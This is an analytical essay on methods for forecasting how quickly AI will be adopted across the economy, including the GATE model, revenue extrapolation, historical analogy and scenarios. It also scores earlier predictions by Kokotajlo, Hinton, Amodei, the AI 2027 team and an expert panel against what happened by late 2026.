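The variable I is spending on software research, and θ sets how productive that spending is. λ allows for duplicated work and φ for discoveries getting harder to make, as in the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Hardware follows an equation of the same form.

Another equation converts effective compute into automation:

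f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, and f₀ is the share it can do at the start. C measures the capability of the best AI in units of effective compute. Further automation begins when C passes C₀, and AI can do every task once C reaches T. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in C automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. If C also grew tenfold every year, AI would be able to do all of these tasks four years after C passed C₀.

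The model then counts how much work AI does. For each task i that AI can do, the number of "digital workers" is:

N_i = computing power assigned to the task / computing power one digital worker needs

Human and digital workers on a task simply add up. The last equation gives the economy's output:

Y = A × H^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ, where H = (∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

L_i is the number of people doing task i, and H combines all human and digital labour. K is machines and buildings, F is land and natural resources, and A is the general level of technology, which the model holds constant. The exponents α and μ set how much K and F matter. ρ determines how much one neglected task holds back the rest. Its default value, −0.65, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti, who expect stronger bottlenecks, prefer an elasticity of 0.3.

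*GATE* includes no delay between capability and use, which would belong between the second and third equations. As soon as AI can do a task, the economy can assign digital workers to it. In the model, a benevolent planner runs the entire economy to maximise people's consumption over time. The planner doesn't have to persuade customers or get a licence from a medical regulator. The model also omits rules that might keep AI from working as a lawyer or judge, although the paper mentions them as a possible addition.

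The model does include the time it takes to build things. Adding an amount I to the stock of machines and buildings costs:

I + a × I² / (2K)

If *a* is one year, expanding the stock by 10% within a year costs 5% more than the usual price, and doubling it in that time costs 50% more. In the model, people who lose their work to AI either move to other tasks at once or never work again, depending on the setting the user chooses, though real workers would fall somewhere in between.

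With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) call extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They tried three additions that slow the economy down: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who never change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. But none of them makes firms or governments slower to adopt AI, so the result is little help in judging the objection that adoption takes time.

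The model's investment figures also don't match actual investment. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate, their data centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference but suspect that the world is investing too little. Slow adoption could be part of the explanation, since investors value distant profits less. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in ten years is worth 39 cents today, which would justify spending considerably less, but nowhere near 50 times less.

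Epoch AI says GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and considers them more reliable for general patterns than for numbers. They are best read as an illustration of what AI might do to an economy if people and businesses adopted it without hesitation. They aren't an upper limit, though, because the model leaves out any new technology that AI might invent outside computing.

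### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is one of the few measures that already account for the delay in adoption, because a company rarely keeps paying for a product it hasn't started to use. According to figures Amodei gave Patel early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then roughly tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

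The table projects growth from $10 billion at three rates, which span the three- to tenfold a year that Amodei thinks possible even for extremely capable AI.

| End of year | Tenfold a year | Fivefold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2026 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $250 billion | $90 billion |
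| 2028 | $10 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $270 billion |
| 2029 | $100 trillion | $6.25 trillion | $810 billion |

If a single company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $10 trillion in three years, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that employers worldwide pay in wages. A year later it would be close to the output of the world economy. Growth therefore has to slow within a few years. Amodei agrees, and guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026.

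Growth had not yet slowed in January. Tenfold growth a year is about 21% a month, which would have added around $2 billion to annual revenue in the first month. Amodei reported an increase of "another few billion". But one month is weak evidence about a year, and past growth can't show when growth will slow, just as the early part of an S-shaped curve gives little information about its ceiling.

Revenue is also an uncertain guide to how widely AI has spread. A company's sales can grow because it takes customers from rivals, or because programmers who already use its product use it more. If prices fall by half, twice as much use brings in the same revenue. Adding up the revenue of all AI companies would remove the effect of customers switching between them, but not the effects of heavier use by existing customers or changes in price.

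Some forecasters instead use revenue as evidence of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project added revenue to its model in 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Using revenue this way also requires an assumption about adoption, because low revenue could mean either that the AI is weak or that customers are slow to adopt it.

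### Historical analogy

A forecaster can also assume that AI will spread about as fast as earlier technologies did. The bank Goldman Sachs does this in a forecast that the economist Tom Cunningham summarises in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Goldman Sachs judged that AI could do 13 of 39 kinds of work activity across more than 900 occupations, leaving out outdoor and physical jobs. It estimated that AI could raise American productivity by 15% over about ten years, or 1.4% a year. It based the timing on a historical pattern in which productivity booms begin about 20 years after a technical breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology.

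This rule gives very different dates depending on how one applies it to AI:

- Twenty years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, is 2032.
- Twenty years after the launch of ChatGPT is 2042.
- Half of American firms would be using AI by early 2029 if adoption continued at the pace the Census Bureau measured between November 2025 and October 2026.
- More than half already use it, according to the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues.

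The method has the advantage of using delays that actually occurred, including those caused by obstacles nobody foresaw. Its main weakness is that it can't account for anything new about AI, such as agents that do much of their own installation.

### Writing scenarios

Scenario writers imagine a plausible next event, ask what would follow from it, and continue from there. They have to decide separately how quickly each institution reacts. In *AI 2027*, for example, employers of programmers react within months while the drug regulator stays slow. No other method requires forecasters to be so specific about who adopts AI and who slows its adoption.

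A scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true in full, though a vivid story can easily seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%.

Sarma and colleagues think scenarios are more useful for preparing than for predicting. Defence planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A health ministry could similarly work out what it would do if AI took over most hospital administration within a year. Assumptions still matter, though. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

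### The forecasts of late 2026

Patel became much more confident in rapid progress during 2026, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Early in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, the researcher who had started the GATE project, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

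| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
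| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts | 2025 | AI assists with 18% of American work hours | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | AI could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Several of these forecasts could be true together. AI might match the best experts by 2030 but assist with only 18% of work hours that year, and automating all work, including physical work, might then take until 2040. "Full automation" is ambiguous because it can mean either that AI could do all the work or that it actually does.

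Patel and the panel do disagree, however. They gave dates at least 17 years apart for almost the same development. The panel answered in April and May, before many of the year's results in mathematics, so some of its members may have changed their minds since.

Forecasters often revise their estimates, and often in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters over time. In 2025, only one of those who revised their estimates moved theirs earlier, while between January and April 2026 everyone who revised did so. The visualization points out that people who weigh evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will revise next. A run of revisions in one direction may mean that forecasters react too slowly to news or that they influence each other.

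All these forecasts give dates, but whether a take-off is hard depends on how long the change takes, which few forecasters have estimated. The panel's forecast of work hours implies about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%, Davidson's guess implies about ten, and Amodei's range for revenue growth implies two to four. All three are well above the year or so that a hard take-off would take, even though Davidson and Amodei both expect AI itself to become extremely capable very quickly.

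That agreement deserves only moderate weight. The 16-year figure comes from extending a forecast for 2030 far beyond that year, Davidson called his figure uncertain, and Amodei was talking about money. The three estimates are also averages over the whole economy, so they are compatible with much faster change in a field such as mathematics.

### Why evidence may not settle the dispute step by step

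Researchers can test whether larger training runs still make AI more capable by doing the next one, and whether AI is speeding up AI research by tracking how much of that research it does. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute about how fast AI will spread may be harder to settle in small steps like these.

People who expect AI to remove its own barriers and people who expect those barriers to last agree that today's AI will meet ordinary obstacles. If the share of American firms using AI rises from 24% to 30% next year, neither side has a reason to change its mind. In the language of probability, an observation shifts the odds between two theories only if one of them made it more likely:

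new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under one theory / probability under the other)

When both theories predict the same thing, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Both theories predict weak productivity figures, so those figures don't help decide between them. People's own reports of how much AI helps them are too unreliable to use instead.

Sarma and colleagues suggest developing a theory of which abilities AI would need to overcome particular obstacles, in addition to waiting for far more capable systems. For a hospital that wants AI to schedule its operations, such a theory might separate the work an agent could do, such as connecting the software and training the staff, from decisions that only the hospital's board or a regulator can make. If that work caused most of the delay, better AI should shorten the delay a lot.

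The difficulty is greatest if AI has to pass some threshold before it can start removing obstacles. If its ability to overcome them grows gradually, the delay should shrink with each generation of models. Researchers could look for this now by recording how long similar insurers take to reorganise their claims departments after buying an AI system. If insurers that bought in 2025 took two years and those that bought in 2027 took six months, that would be good evidence that AI was removing barriers to its own adoption. If both groups took two years, people who expect gradual acceleration should become less confident, but those who believe in a threshold could still reasonably say that AI had not reached it.

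## How earlier forecasts of AI's spread have turned out

In recent years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve and how much people would use it. They have more often expected it to replace workers or disrupt politics too soon. But few forecasts about society have reached their target dates, and the famous ones are not a representative sample.

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

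In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and so on for each later year. He expected events to diverge from his story quickly.

Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table compares some of the essay's claims with what happened.

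| Year in the essay | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within a year or so | Broadly right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda floods American politics | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers stop focusing on size and make models "run longer" before answering | Right |
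| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | Right |
| 2026 | "The Internet is now divided into territories" with their own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |
| 2026 | AI has not yet sped up world economic growth | Right |

Kokotajlo foresaw the path from chatbots to models that reason at length and then to agents, and he got the dates roughly right. He wrongly expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. AI also played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he forecast.

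In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but those about society "overall not directionally correct". They say he conceded the point about society in a podcast with one of them. With Collier, he again accepted that he had been wrong about propaganda and separate internets but denied that he had exaggerated AI's spread. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and by his count billions already did.

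The verdict on his social predictions is therefore too broad. He was right about growth and too cautious about the number of users, but wrong about what people would do with AI in politics. He could extrapolate measured trends in the technology, such as the falling cost of computing, but his political predictions required guessing what companies would want. He assumed technology companies would keep using moderation to influence political debate and that conservatives would build their own internet in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies moved towards neutrality or supported Donald Trump.

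Some of the propaganda may also have come later than Kokotajlo forecast. American campaigns began spending heavily on AI-made advertisements only in 2026, and these were mostly ordinary advertisements, not the models trained to change opinions that he had imagined. He told Collier that he still didn't know how much bots influence online debate, because the people who run them don't publish their results.

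### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years are now over. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, which also suggests strong demand. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

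Hinton wrongly inferred that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if AI read images better. Reading images is only part of the job, and if AI makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may order more scans. Slow adoption can't explain why his forecast failed, at least at the Mayo Clinic, which adopted AI eagerly and still hired more radiologists.

People sometimes cite the wrong evidence against Hinton's forecast. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) refers to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, but Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

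If students had followed Hinton's mistaken advice in 2016, American hospitals would now be short of radiologists, because training one takes about nine years after university.

Forecasts about self-driving cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. By the end of 2025 Waymo, the leading American operator, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas, and it opened in more cities in 2026. Driverless taxis are a normal service in some places, but most people still can't order one.

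Kokotajlo's essay was too pessimistic about when self-driving cars would work, whereas Musk was wrong about how soon they would be common. In the essay's version of 2023, the cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon", but in August of that year California allowed two companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

### Ninety per cent of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Early in 2026 he told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but he did not say whether it had happened by September.

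Amodei's original words did not limit the forecast to his own company. It was roughly right about the most eager adopters but almost certainly wrong about all code. At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, and most programmers did not yet use agents in 2025.

Amodei himself called 90% "a very weak criterion" because many people had taken him to mean that firms would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of much more demanding milestones:

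- AI writes all the code.
- AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all the tasks that software engineers do today, while people move on to managing the work.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expects even the last of these to happen, but he gave Patel no date for it. Patel pointed out that the first milestone matters little, because compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, have long written all the code that computers actually run, and programmers kept their jobs. Similarly, early in 2026 AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code but, by Amodei's estimate, had sped up the company's work only modestly.

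### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The *AI 2027* team has graded its scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. For example, if the scenario has a test score rising by 13 points over some period and the real score rises by 6.5, progress is going at half the predicted pace.

The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of real progress matches about eight months in the scenario. Nearly half of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each subject before averaging across subjects. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

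| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Use of AI assistants for everyday tasks | Not widespread | Not widespread |

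The coding score was 72% when *AI 2027* came out, and it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. *AI 2027* overestimated some capabilities in 2025, but one of its forecasts about social change, that most people would ignore the new assistants, was correct.

By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The team was grading its own forecast, but Johannes Haus, an outside consultant, reached a similar result. He divided the scenario into 66 testable claims and estimated the pace at about 70% until late in the year. MIT Technology Review reported his estimate in its own check of the scenario, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

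In that check, Kokotajlo said that core capabilities were now ahead of schedule. Revenue was also ahead. The scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The scenario's predictions about the public and the markets for 2026 were less accurate. It predicted that 10,000 people would march against AI in Washington and that the stock market would rise by 30%, but neither happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that the scenario's forecasts about AI models were good but that those about the models' social and economic effects were wrong.

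This judgement is a little harsh. In the scenario, junior programmers also struggle to find work by late 2026, and employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, including programming, although AI may be only part of the reason. Public opposition grew too, but people voted against data centres instead of marching. The scenario's largest social changes come in 2027 and 2028, so nobody can score them yet.

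### The expert panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel set questions with fixed dates, which makes its forecasts easier to score than a story. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several of these forecasts with events. Some of the questions run to the end of 2026, but AI had already passed the predicted level.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
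|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
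| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, and closer to the results than the typical member's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

The heads of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if one counts only the most eager adopters.

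The share of work done with AI's help is the most useful result for judging how fast AI is spreading, because it measures how much people use it. The forecast for this share was too low by almost a third of the actual figure, but the panel's longer forecast may still be right. Its median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. An S-shaped curve from 4% in November 2024 to 18% at the end of 2030 passes through a little over 5% at the end of 2025. If the figures measure the same thing, use has grown only slightly faster than needed to reach the 2030 forecast.

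Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. They underestimated the technology but not its economic effects, at least over one or two years.

### Forecasts that progress would be slow

The largest error on record concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

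Even people who follow AI closely and often revise their forecasts underestimated how fast it would advance. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts of AI capabilities for the year. By early March, her estimate of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She later thought this forecast had clearly failed, but found the outcome more ambiguous when she checked.

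Leopold Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that open-source models would fade, which would have left the best AI with a few companies. Instead, open-weight models stayed within months of the best closed ones, so AI became available to more organisations than he had expected. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions and finds this one the most clearly wrong. It rates three others as on track and the rest as open or too early to judge.

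In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no deadline for either prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is close to being tested. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models, but it projected from the trend that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even if they do, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the fair comparison is with a team of forecasters who use software. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to settle because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. Experiments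 have to use small stakes, such as a few dollars lost on a quiz.

### Is there a systematic error?

Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, and Pethokoukis reaches a similar verdict on *AI 2027*. A stronger claim is that people underestimate capability and overestimate social effects in the short run. The scored forecasts only partly fit this pattern.

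Forecasters have often overestimated what AI would be able to do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several early examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. Forecasts can also shift quickly from too high to too low. Respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. A year later, most complaints were that forecasts had been too low.

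"Social effect" also covers both the use of AI and its consequences, which forecasters got wrong in opposite directions. They underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots, how much revenue AI companies would earn and what share of work would be done with AI's help, but overestimated consequences such as redundant radiologists, separate internets and mass protests. This matches the difference between adopting a tool and changing how an institution works. Forecasters who expect better AI to lead quickly to both will tend to be right about adoption but predict institutional change too early.

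#### How few cases there are

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of AI forecasting, and the shortage is worst for forecasts of social change. The cases in this section include about a dozen claims about society, several of them by Kokotajlo or his team. The cases are also not independent, because mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all rose faster than expected in 2026 for much the same reason. Those three results are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

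A few years of correctly predicting little change is also weak evidence against a hard take-off. If a take-off had a 10% chance of starting in any given year, someone who predicted "no large change" every year would still have a 59% chance of being right five years in a row (0.9⁵), but would fail to predict the take-off when it came. The forecasters who correctly expected no visible effect on GDP by 2026 may have understood the bottlenecks well, or they may have assumed that each year would resemble the last.

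#### What famous forecasts leave out

The success rate depends heavily on who collected the forecasts and why.

| Collection | Which forecasts it includes | How many came true |
|---|---|---|
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Failed forecasts and open ones | None of those settled |
| AI Forecast Ledger, August 2026 | "The loudest public predictions about AI" | 1 of 5 settled |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | About ten a year by its own writers | 33 of 69, and 13 more in part |

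AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one success, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its four failures include Hinton's forecast, Amodei's forecast about code, and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Those three were about work, but Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was about ability, and it failed too. The list is therefore weak evidence that forecasts about work fail more often than forecasts about ability.

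Five cases are also too few for a reliable success rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review published by an investor, got 48% of its predictions fully right by its own grading. A forecaster with that record would still have about a 20% chance of getting at most one of five predictions right.

Well-known forecasts are a biased sample because people tend to repeat bold ones, which fail more often than cautious ones. People then repeat the memorable failures even more. Journalists still quote Hinton's forecast about radiologists ten years later, but hardly anyone remembers a forecaster who correctly expected a hospital to buy more software and hire more doctors.

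The selection also favours people who predict slow change, because they rarely give dates that could prove them wrong. Hinton set a deadline of five or ten years and Amodei set one of six months, so both forecasts could be checked. A forecast that AI will take decades to transform most institutions won't reach its deadline until the 2040s or later, although a hard take-off would refute it sooner. Until then, a collection of settled forecasts will contain many failed predictions of rapid social change and very few of slow change, whichever side is right.
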